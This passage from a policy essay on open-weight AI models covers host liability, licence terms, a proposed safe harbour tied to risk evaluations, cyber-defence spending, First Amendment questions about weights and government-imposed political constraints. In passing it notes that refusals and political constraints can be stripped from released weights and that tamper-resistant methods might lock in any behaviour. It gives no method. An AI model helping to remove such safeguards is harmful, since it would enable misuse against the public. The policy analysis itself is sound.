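The US government has considered a cruder approach. Sharma describes a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Because liability would depend on a model's country of origin, a company would be punished for offering an unaltered Qwen model to an accountant but not for offering a Llama model with its refusals removed. A duty aimed at misuse would have to depend on what a model will do and who is using it.

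Developers can also try to control hosts through licences. Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3, and a developer could put safety terms in such an agreement. A big company with a reputation and assets would probably comply, but others may not. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

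### Safe harbours and public defences

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give the leading American labs a safe harbour, which is protection from legal liability for companies that meet certain conditions. It would let the labs cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law, as they want to do. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

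This would give developers outside China something to build on, and it would reward openness without compelling it. Its safety would depend almost entirely on the evaluation, which would have to include a worst-case test. Otherwise, a lab could earn legal protection for releasing a model that becomes dangerous a few days later. The schedule is also a risk, because a lab that has promised a model by a certain date and needs the legal protection will press the evaluators to approve it.

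Spending on defences is the one policy in the table that helps even if every safeguard in every model fails. The June order's section on cyber defence has had less attention than its section on testing, but the case for it is stronger. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Repairs protect against closed models, open models and human hackers. But they take time and money to install, and the order has no comparable programme for biological threats or fraud.

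### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should have free-speech protections regardless. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court decided that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them line by line or can read them, so they resemble a machine more than an essay. But researchers publish them to share their work, and a government that can forbid a model's publication gains some power over the information people get from models.

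American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication in advance instead of punishing its misuse later. Because value constraints are not durable once a model's weights are public, stopping publication in advance is the only kind of restriction likely to achieve much. People want a licence requirement because it applies before release, but that also makes it legally vulnerable.

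The Supreme Court has allowed some advance licensing under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it held that the censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and obtain a prompt court decision. A similar licence for weights would need clear criteria and a fast route to a judge. The classified threshold in the June order would be hard to reconcile with those requirements, because a developer can hardly dispute a test it isn't allowed to see.

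The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic, followed by OpenAI's agreement to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system in practice. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but calls on Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override for any such restriction, including one on open-weight models.

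### When the required constraint is political

The same think tank fears that the administration could secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of approving it. Chinese developers already work under rules about political content. Once a model's weights are public, companies like Perplexity can remove political constraints without Beijing's permission, so a government that requires such constraints faces the same limit as one that requires refusals.

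The requirement would still have an effect, because most people use a model without altering it. A government can also enforce its official line on hosted services at home through filters that aren't part of the downloaded model. It cannot enforce it on copies abroad or copies held by people willing to alter them.

This gives people who want durable safety constraints reason for some caution. Several tamper-resistant methods work on whatever behaviour the developer chooses to protect. If somebody invents one that lasts, a government could use it to make a model's answers about Tiananmen as hard to change as its refusals about nerve gas. Data filtering carries less of this risk, because missing history is much easier to restore than rare technical knowledge.
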